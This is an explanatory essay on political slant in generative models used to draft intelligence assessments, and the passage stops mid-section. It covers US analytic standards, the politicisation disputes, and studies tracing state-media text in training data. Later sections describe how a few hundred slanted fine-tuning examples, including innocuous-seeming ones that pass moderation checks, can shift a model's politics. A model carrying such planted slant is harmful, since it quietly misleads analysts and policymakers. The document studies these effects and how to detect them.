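# Ideological Bias in Generative Models and the Objectivity of Intelligence Analysis

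## What objectivity means in intelligence analysis, and where language models enter

Intelligence services have begun to use language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, to sort reports and draft assessments. If a developer has trained a model on a political doctrine, the assessments it drafts may reflect that doctrine even though readers take them to be impartial. Researchers have raised this concern about Chinese military models in particular.

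### From raw reports to a judgement

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement about what is happening, or is likely to happen, that analysts prepare for someone who has to make a decision. It is one kind of analytic product, along with briefings and warning reports. Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence work as delegation in *AI and Expertise*. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or watch its missile sites in person, so an intelligence service observes and interprets them on the policymaker's behalf. Delegation is of little use if the policymaker has to redo the work to decide whether to believe it.

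A US intelligence assessment from early 2025 shows how analysts get from a question to a judgement. Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who was then on the National Security Council staff at the White House, describes it in *What They Want to Hear*. The new Trump administration wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, to invade the United States. The question's wording closely matched the legal condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law on detaining and removing foreigners. Curlee passed the question to the National Intelligence Council, the most senior analytic body in US intelligence.

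To answer such a question, analysts start with raw reports, including intercepted calls, accounts from human sources, and satellite pictures. Each report from the field comes with a description of its source and warnings about how far to trust it. If a source claims that an official met a gang leader, analysts ask how the source could know, whether the source has a reason to mislead, whether other reporting fits, and what else might explain the meeting. They then draft a judgement and give it a probability. Reviewers check the draft, and analysts who disagree can record their dissent. The most important judgements go into the President's Daily Brief. The Council concluded that the gang Tren de Aragua had not entered the country at the direction of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a conclusion that undercut the administration's case in court.

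### Directive 203

American analysts do this work under a written standard. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken judgements about Iraqi weapons. Zulauf, a former ombudsperson for analysis, highlights three of its sections in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. They require the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (the ODNI) coordinates the 18 US agencies, to ensure that agencies analyse alternatives and that finished products are objective and independent of political considerations, and to appoint someone to whom analysts can take complaints of bias.

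Intelligence Community Directive 203 turns those duties into rules. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced a 2007 version. Later amendments made the ombuds an independent post and required agency heads to train analysts in the standards every year. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the official summary *IC Analytic Standards*.

The five analytic standards require analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine further standards of tradecraft, the working methods of the profession. Objectivity requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and consider contrary information, including information that conflicts with the agency's earlier position. Independence means that nobody may shape an assessment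 to advocate for "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint".

The tradecraft standards are mostly meant to let readers check the reasoning. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative explanations. They must also address what the customer needs to know, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgements, be accurate, and use visual material where it helps. Under the accuracy standard, analysts also should not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong. Objectivity in this sense is a way of handling evidence, so an assessment that always takes the middle position or declines to answer fails the standard.

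For probabilities, analysts must choose from a fixed vocabulary:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

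An analyst who writes that an attack is "likely" is therefore giving it a probability between 55 and 80 per cent. Confidence concerns the quality of the evidence and logic behind a judgement, while likelihood concerns the event. An analyst with excellent sources can have high confidence that the odds of an event are roughly even. The Directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

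### Politicisation, and the dispute in the United States

People were politicising intelligence, bending analysis to suit a policy, a leader or a doctrine, long before language models existed. In 1967 the US military command in Vietnam and the CIA disagreed over the size of the enemy's forces. According to Curlee, General William Westmoreland reduced the estimates to show progress, over the objection of the CIA analyst Samuel Adams, and the scale of the Tet Offensive some months later showed they were too low. Most cases are harder to trace, and often nobody gives an order. Leaders signal the answer they want through the questions they keep asking, or they bypass the analysts, as a Pentagon office did in 2002 and 2003 when it took raw reporting on Iraqi weapons straight to senior officials.

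The word is also used as an accusation. Richard Betts, a scholar cited by Curlee, observed that analysts and policymakers tend to use it against each other when they dislike each other's conclusions. Such accusations are common in the present American dispute.

The Trump administration maintains that the intelligence agencies were already biased. Donald Trump promised to "clean out all of the corrupt actors" in them (Michigan Public, *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, 2026). Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence until June 2026, set up a group to root out politicisation and leaks, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe spoke of "well-documented politicization" at a Cabinet meeting, according to Just Security.

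The most concrete support for this view came on 20 February 2026, when, according to the CIA (2026), Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 of the agency's products for failing the standards of tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel, had selected them from hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review under the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed. The agency published redacted versions of three, which covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020), and women's role in recruitment to violent white extremism (2021). Lyngaas (2026) points out in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that one came from each of the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. *CIA Yanks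 19 Docs Compromised By Leftist Activism* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Federalist, alleges that the three reports took sides in other countries' domestic politics, strayed outside the CIA's role, and drew on left-wing media and advocacy groups.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected the same day. In his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), he agreed that analytic integrity matters but argued that intelligence professionals should judge it, not a board of political appointees. Several former officials who read the three reports also questioned the grounds for the decision, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. Outsiders can test the charge on only those three, which the CIA's director selected, and 19 out of hundreds is a small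 share. Still, the complaint about topics and sources has some merit, because a service can show a political preference in what it chooses to study and whom it chooses to cite, even if every judgement it prints is sound.

The Venezuela assessment gives critics of the administration more direct evidence, because Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, gave a political reason for changing it. He wrote to intelligence officials that it needed "some rewriting" and more analytic work "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", in a message that Axios' *Gabbard tightens grip on intel assessments after Venezuela clash* (2025) quotes from the New York Times. The Council's acting chair stood by the assessment, and Gabbard removed him. She also moved the Council from the CIA to ODNI headquarters, which a spokesperson presented as a step against politicisation, as the Council on Foreign Relations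 notes.

The extent of the pressure is harder to establish. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes reporting by Shane Harris of The Atlantic on the CIA ombudsman's annual staff survey, in which the number of respondents who worry that political influence is undermining objectivity has risen significantly since Trump's return. But the survey is voluntary, its results are unpublished, and it is unclear how many people answered. It also measures staff concern rather than whether political influence changed any analytic conclusions.

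Not every official complaint is a pretext. Curlee, a severe critic, grants that Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems. These included a rushed timetable and the use of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump, despite senior analysts' objections. However, a bipartisan Senate committee had already upheld the assessment.

Jay Clayton became Director in August 2026. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he has been scrapping projects of the two previous directors. *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes an NBC News report that he has also asked some of the removed staff to come back. These changes to staffing and spending do not settle the argument over who applies the standards. Curlee complains that Directive 203 binds analysts but not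 the leaders who bury their work.

### Models in the analyst's office

The CIA is bringing language models into intelligence analysis while the argument goes on. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Ellis described AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. He expects them in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The agency has already produced one intelligence report that no human helped write, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ratcliffe has promised "smart risks" with the technology but insists that people will still make the decisions, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

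Researchers have begun to test models against Directive 203. A model that checks drafts against the standards applies somebody's reading of them, though this may sound like the safest of these uses. If an agency trained the model on examples of good and bad analysis, someone would have to decide whether to label the 19 products good or bad.

How such a decision could get into a model depends on how developers make the model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they gather an enormous collection of text, and the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next piece more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next piece. This average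 does not measure whether the text is true. If a thousand newspapers print the same official sentence and the developers do not remove the copies, the sentence counts a thousand times.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An intelligence service might assemble a few thousand, each pairing a set of raw reports with the assessment an experienced analyst wrote from them. The training method can be the same as in pretraining, but the model now learns a format, a tone, and a usual way of getting from evidence to conclusions. Whoever chooses the examples therefore partly determines what the model will conclude.

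In preference training, a language model produces two answers to the same question and raters mark the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, which gives any answer *A* a score *r*(*A*). In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers *A* to *B* is σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)), where σ converts any number into a probability and equal scores give one half. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some replace many of the human raters with another model that follows written rules. In either case the score represents approval, and raters who share a political outlook may approve of an answer partly for its politics.

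### Slant and its four forms

Slant, or ideological bias, is a systematic push of a model's content towards one political position, as distinct from random error. Suppose that each of a model's probability estimates equals the right figure plus a fixed push *b* plus random noise. Averaging 100 independent estimates typically shrinks the noise to a tenth of its size but leaves *b* unchanged. One bad assessment therefore cannot establish slant, and a second opinion from the same model does not remove it. Analysts with mixed politics may correct one another, but they could all share *b* if they rely on the same model.

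Slant also differs from invention, which means making up facts or sources. A reader can catch an invented report by looking for it in the files, but this check can miss slant because a slanted assessment may contain only true sentences. The two overlap only when the inventions consistently favour the same side.

Slant takes four forms: omission, framing, skewed judgement and misplaced confidence. In an imaginary case, a coast guard ship from country A collides with a fishing boat from country B in waters that both countries claim, and a model slanted towards A drafts the assessment. The draft omits the radar track that shows the ship turning towards the boat. People omit evidence too. In Baghdad in 2005, Curlee watched a general delete a graph of rising attacks from a briefing an hour before a call with the president. The model's draft also frames the collision as a "patrol" meeting an "intrusion".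 These nouns imply that the waters belong to A before the draft has presented any evidence.

Skewed judgement affects the conclusion itself. The draft includes all the reports and describes them neutrally, but it calls an accident "likely" when most of them point to a deliberate ramming. With misplaced confidence, the conclusion points the right way but is stated too strongly or too weakly, whichever is politically convenient. The draft calls a finding that suits A "almost certain" when the evidence supports only "likely", and calls an equally well-supported finding against A a "roughly even chance". A model that overstates everything to the same degree is badly calibrated but not slanted.

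Misplaced confidence may be the hardest of the four for a busy reader to notice, because fluent prose hides it. AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, and analysts may give them too much weight, according to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal.

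## Slant from the text a model first learns from

A model can become slanted in pretraining, before its developers fine-tune it or ask people to rate its answers. Most pretraining text comes from the open web. Some governments publish a great deal there for free, while many independent newspapers put their work behind paywalls, so the mix of text a developer collects depends partly on politics and money.

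### Why repeated text counts for more

The average that pretraining lowers, called the loss, has this formula:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *w*ₜ is the actual word at position *t* of a document, and the words after the bar are those that precede *w*ₜ in the document. The sum covers all *N* positions in all the documents, so every copy of a text adds its own terms.

Suppose that ten documents contain the words "the election was". Nine are copies of one official article and continue with "fair". The tenth is an independent report and continues with "rigged". If the model gives each word a probability of one half, its total loss on these ten positions is 10 × 0.69, or 6.9, using natural logarithms. If it gives "fair" 0.9 and "rigged" 0.1, the total is 9 × 0.11 + 2.30, or about 3.3. This is the lowest possible total, so training moves the model towards giving "fair"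 a probability of 0.9. Without the eight extra copies, the same two independent sources would supply one document each, and the best probability for each word would be one half.

A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, including that text's style and language. It can therefore learn to continue a party newspaper differently from a dissident's blog, and its answer to a question in Chinese is likely to draw more heavily on what it learned from Chinese documents.

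Developers try to remove duplicates, with mixed success. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a family of open training sets. FineWeb is built from crawls, in which a program saves web pages. Its makers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing them across the whole collection would leave 58 million articles, so each article appears about twice on average.

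Some developers also repeat text on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. Tilde repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times so that the larger ones would dominate less. This helps the model write Latvian or Maltese, but it also multiplies the weight of whatever those documents contain.

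### Official text in Chinese training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) traced official Chinese text from training data to models' answers in six studies. The sample of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, consisted of two sets of articles. About 530,000 were newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

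In the first study, they searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training set with about 189 million Chinese documents. They counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences overlapped enough (a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, where 1 is identical). Two research assistants checked a sample. Even among the weakest matches, one judged that 86% of the pairs contained copied text, and the other judged that 95% did.

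About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was close to that average for documents about football or the weather. For documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, it ranged from just over 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Intelligence analysts are more likely to ask about leaders than about football, so the overall average understates the rate for the topics they are likely to ask about.

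Most of the matching documents shared passages with the official text rather than reprinting it, and only about 12% came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery maker. Blocking official websites will therefore leave most of this material in the training data. Removing duplicates, which CulturaX's makers had already done, does not catch it either, because a page that shares only a standard official sentence with other pages is not a duplicate.

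Waight and colleagues found that CulturaX contains about 41 times as many documents matching official text as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own web address. But this count misses copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for official text, the ratio fell to about 12, which is the fairer comparison.

The companies behind commercial models keep their training data secret, so the second study tested what the models could recite. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase. They counted the phrase as memorised if changing fewer than about 40% of the characters in the model's continuation would turn it into the real ending.

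The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the figures. The researchers found that the openings of official phrases had more varied endings in CulturaX than the openings of the other phrases did, which is evidence against the official phrases being easier to guess.

These rates do not measure how much official text a model has absorbed, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise. A model that can finish an official slogan may still answer questions about the government critically.

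### Retraining a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether official text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining in three separate runs. One run used government-scripted news. Another used unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The last used CulturaX documents of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media. Each version then received the same short fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

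For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the retrained model's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If retraining had made no difference, it would have chosen the retrained model's answer about 50% of the time. After retraining on 6,400 examples of scripted news, it chose that model's answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

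The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The unscripted news is the more useful comparison because, like the scripted news, it came from controlled media and covered similar subjects. Learning more Chinese, or more about Chinese politics, therefore cannot easily explain the extra effect of the scripts. The topic categories were broad, though, and some differences in subject remained.

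After 64,000 examples, the versions answered differently when asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on CulturaX answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

This is the only study in which the researchers altered a model's training data, so it provides the direct evidence that official text changes a model's answers. But it used small models in artificial conditions. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the official text last, and later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones. In a commercial model's training data, such text is scattered among trillions of other words. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, which suggests that later training can offset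 some of it. The main result still held when they repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. English answers shifted too, but less. An analyst who questioned such a model in English would see less of the slant than a colleague who questioned it in Chinese.

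### Chinese against English, and 37 countries

If commercial models have learned from official Chinese text, they should answer more favourably to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this in the fourth study by putting the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each was originally in. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

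When a language model judged the answers, the larger model from each company showed the wider gap. The answer to the Chinese question won 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese than in English. A slant that begins with one government's media can therefore affect answers about that government's partners.

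The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked. The researchers also looked at a sample of 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics. Nearly half were requests to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and about 30% sought information or an opinion. Drafting is also one of the main uses that intelligence services have in mind for models.

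The researchers varied only the language of the question in these two studies, so language does cause the difference in the answers. The reason for this effect is less certain. Official text may be responsible, but Chinese writers working without state direction may also think better of China than writers in English do. Developers may also train their models differently in the two languages after pretraining. The difference does not show which answer is more accurate, since the English answer could also be slanted.

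Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer must follow government rules on content. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both languages. Both developers can collect the same web text, so a gap this consistent probably has other causes as well.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so most text in that language is likely to come from that country. Four models answered about 134 questions on each country's politics, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had on the Reporters Without Borders index, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. For the freest countries, the answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

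Waight and colleagues describe this last result as correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much their people publish online and how well models handle their languages. To check whether models give more favorable answers about any country in these languages, the researchers also used them to ask about the United States and China. The trend appeared only for questions about the home country, which rules out that explanation.

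They argue that state control of the media best explains the six results together, while granting that each has other possible explanations. This is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown because outsiders cannot retrain those models without the official text.

### The 2026 replication

The researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that their paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and that by then companies had largely retired the models it tested. The researchers therefore repeated the tests of commercial models on systems current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

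Messing, a co-author, reports that every newer model still gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. This slant has persisted through two years of improvements to the models. However, the new tests add no causal evidence, because the researchers could not change the models' training data.

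They did expose a weakness in the comparison between languages. *Cross-Model Audit*, a page on the replication's website, points out that a model favouring a government in every language will show only a small gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro is such a model. It ranked first for favourability to China in both Chinese and English when Messing instead compared nine models with one another.

Messing also found much higher rates of memorisation in the newer models. Larger models do memorise more, but part of the rise may come from a change in the test. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, reports that the researchers told the newer models to continue each phrase without comment, which they had not done in the same way with the older ones. In comparisons within a single model, which avoid this problem, the rates for official phrases were still at or above those for general web text.

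This slant can arise without deliberate manipulation. In their Good Authority article, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect future attempts.

### What the crawlers still collect

Li and colleagues started with a list of state media websites around the world, from public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets such as Russia's RT, and looked for their pages in FineWeb. They took ratings of government control over each outlet from a database called State Media Monitor and reduced its seven levels to two, controlled and independent.

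In English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the change came in two jumps. In 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while those from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking the crawlers. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says most large news organisations block AI companies' crawlers because the companies do not pay for access.

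The rise to 93% is less dramatic as a share of the whole web. State media of all kinds made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares above gives a rise in controlled outlets from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%, and a fall in independent state media from about 0.22% to about 0.01%. The main change between those two years was therefore the near disappearance of public broadcasters such as the BBC. Li and colleagues did not calculate state media's share of news pages alone, which would be more informative.

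Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 ratings to pages from every year. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. As a result, about nine million American pages count as controlled, even those from years when the database rated the agency independent. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%. But the controlled group includes Voice of America and Qatar's Al Jazeera alongside Russian and Chinese agencies. These outlets often contradict one another, so the group's growing share need not push a model towards any one position.

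On a particular subject, one government's outlets can still dominate. Li and colleagues compared English-language articles from government-controlled outlets, about 216,000 from Russia and 4,000 from Ukraine. On most topics connected with Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements the researchers extracted. One Russian statement was that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one was that Russia "annexed" it. The comparison leaves out private news organisations and the many other sources from which a model also learns about Crimea. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that outlets like these can also influence a model that retrieves their articles when it answers a question.

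Small languages are more exposed to state media. In FineWeb, state media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and more than half of these come from outlets the state controls. The share in Norwegian Nynorsk is similar to that in Belarusian, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues put the share at 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different training sets and lists of outlets, but much of the gap probably comes from the method. Li and colleagues counted pages by web address, which would miss most of the official Chinese text that Waight and colleagues matched, because it was on other people's sites.

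### Left and right in English training data

Researchers have also examined the politics of the mainly English text used to train Western models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied the data for three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew a random sample of roughly 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pretraining set and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Around 95% were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In one of the smaller sets used later in OLMo 3's training, the ratio reached 6.3 to one.

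Errors in the sorting probably do not explain the imbalance. When Ceron and colleagues tested their method on news articles that people had already labelled, it missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratio may be higher. They also counted news articles by the outlet's known leaning, without using a language model, and found an imbalance in the same direction.

They then compared the models' answers with the views in the training data. They asked each model to respond to 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, and grouped the statements into eight issues such as migration and welfare. Support for a policy in the training documents correlated strongly with support in the model's answers (0.88 on average). Xu and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found a similar relation for issues from US Supreme Court cases.

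Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association, not proof of cause. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The pretraining sets are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's answers would probably fit another model's data almost as well as its own. The finding is consistent with models learning political positions in pretraining, but it is weaker evidence than the Llama experiment with scripted news, because Ceron and colleagues did not retrain a model on a different mix. The similarity between the sets suggests that a developer who swaps one large web collection for another will not change the text's political direction much.

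An excess of left-leaning documents does not by itself make an assessment slanted. Ceron and colleagues do not argue for equal numbers, and there is no reason to think an even split would produce the most accurate answers. The subject of the assessment also matters. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, gender equality and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. Few of these subjects come up in an assessment of a missile programme, but two of the products the CIA retracted in February 2026 concerned LGBT activists and access to contraceptives. A model would probably have learned more about such subjects from left-leaning writers than from right-leaning ones.

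### Filtering Russian state text

Developers can remove unwanted text before training begins. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to undo the influence of particular documents afterwards without damaging the model. Bergmanis and colleagues first filtered the Russian text for Tilde's model by blacklisting websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which are banned in the European Union, but they still found strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text. They then used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 topic groups and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

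Deleting a topic removes everyone who wrote about it in Russian, not just the particular publishers a blacklist would exclude. That can include independent journalists, historians and Russian opponents of the war. Bergmanis and colleagues describe the topic filter only for Russian, so Ukrainian, Polish, Latvian and English documents on the same subjects could stay in. The model therefore learns about the war mostly from text in the languages of Ukraine, its neighbours and its allies. This text may well be more accurate than what the filter removed, but the filter still systematically favours one side's account by omission and could introduce its own slant.

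It is an open question whether the deletion changes the model's answers. The benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues describe cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, and would not detect a political effect. The deletion removed 5% of the Russian documents, a small part of the training data for a model that covers 34 languages. But the share of Russian text lost on the deleted subjects must be far greater than 5%.

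The loss could matter to an intelligence analyst trying to anticipate how Moscow will justify its next move. A model trained on little Russian political text may be worse at reproducing the official argument, even if it is less likely to adopt it. Researchers could test for both effects using the design of the Llama experiment. They could train one small model on all the Russian documents, a second without the blacklisted sites, and a third without either those sites or the deleted topics, then ask all three the same questions about Russia and Ukraine. Comparing the second and third models would separate the effect of removing topics from the effect of removing propaganda sites.

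## Slant from fine-tuning on selected analysis

An intelligence service has little control over the web text in a model's pretraining, but it chooses the examples for fine-tuning. Its past assessments are the obvious source because they already have the right format and tone, but they also reflect the service's habits of judgement, including bad ones.

### What a model copies from an archive

Each fine-tuning example pairs the material an analyst had at the time with the assessment the service issued. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually compute it only on the words of the assessment. Training makes those words more probable, whether or not the assessment turned out to be correct.

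Suppose an archive holds 1,000 reports on naval manoeuvres where the evidence did not show whether a fleet was exercising or preparing to attack. Analysts concluded "hostile" in 900 reports and "routine" in 100, but only 600 of the manoeuvres were in fact hostile.

As with the copied article about an election, the loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the share in the training text, which here is 0.9. The true figure of 60% has no effect because the training data doesn't include the outcomes. A short training run may stop before the probability reaches 0.9. Real reports also contain clues that separate one case from another, so the model also learns which clues past analysts treated as decisive.

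Developers normally test a fine-tuned model on examples they held back from training. That test gives the wrong result here because the held-back reports come from the same archive, and the conclusion in about 90% of them is also "hostile". The table compares a model that has learned the archive's rate of "hostile" conclusions with one that uses the true rate. Lower loss is better.

| Model's probability of "hostile" | Average loss on held-back reports | Average loss on what really happened |
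|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A developer who relied on the held-back reports would pick the worse model. Only a comparison of forecasts with outcomes would reveal the error. For example, the signed forecast error (the average of forecast minus outcome) is +0.3 for the first model and zero for the second. But an intelligence service often can't make this comparison, because it never learns what a foreign captain intended.

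### Three ways to slant an archive

An archive can reach 90% through the choice of topics, the removal of dissenting reports, or edits by reviewers. Each of these causes leaves different traces, so a service needs a different check for each.

Analysts tend to write about manoeuvres that alarm somebody. Suppose a fleet carried out 600 hostile manoeuvres and 400 routine ones, and the service wrote up all the hostile ones but only 67 of the routine ones. All 667 reports could be correct, yet 90% of them would describe hostile manoeuvres. Even comparing the reports with outcomes would not reveal the slant unless the comparison included manoeuvres that nobody had written about. This makes the choice of topics the hardest of the three to detect.

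Removing dissenting reports can produce the same ratio. If analysts wrote up all 1,000 manoeuvres correctly and someone later deleted 333 of the "routine" reports, the archive would again hold 600 "hostile" reports out of 667. A service can detect the deletion by comparing the training set with its full records. If someone instead kept every report but removed the dissent recorded in it, the model would see few examples of disagreement and would probably learn to state judgements too confidently. If the CIA left the products it retracted in February 2026 out of a training set, the overall balance would hardly change, but the model could lose much of what the agency had written on a narrow subject such as pressure on LGBT activists.

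When a reviewer changes "roughly even chance" to "likely" without changing the evidence, the training example pairs the same raw reports with a stronger judgement, and the model learns to read such evidence as the reviewer did. If the National Intelligence Council had rewritten its Venezuela assessment as Joe Kent asked, the archive would now contain such an example. An intelligence service that keeps its drafts can compare them with the final versions. Reviewers also correct real mistakes, so the warning sign is a large number of edits that shift conclusions in the same direction. The question of who selects and approves the examples also arises for the intelligence models that Chinese patents describe.

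### How few examples it takes

A small part of a training set can shift a model's politics. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment. The researchers collected about 6,000 questions on six American political topics, starting from Pew Research opinion surveys. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question without naming either side. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 answers that all leaned one way on one topic, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five.

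GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers as left, right or neutral. Before fine-tuning, 9% of GPT-3.5's answers about the economy leaned right and 87% leaned left. After fine-tuning only on right-leaning material about gender and sexuality, 84% leaned right and 9% left. For Llama 2, the right-leaning share on the economy rose from 17% to 70%.

Even a hundred slanted examples greatly shifted Llama 2's answers on the economy and race, though a hundred right-leaning ones hardly changed its answers on immigration. When Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted answers into 52,000 general ones, so that they made up about 2% of the set, the model's answers still shifted substantially.

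These figures probably exaggerate the effect in ordinary use. When collecting answers, the researchers prompted the models to reflect "a distinct political ideology". They allowed a neutral position but still encouraged the models to take a side, which an analyst would not do. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results. As a check, Claude 3 Sonnet graded answers to a separate political questionnaire on a scale from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, but Llama 2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. The direction of the shift is therefore well supported, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

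### Effects beyond the subject of training

Material that looks sound is the more relevant case for intelligence archives, which contain few partisan arguments about guns or gender. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested this case by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics, written in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. One version of the set leaned right, another left, and a third aimed for balance.

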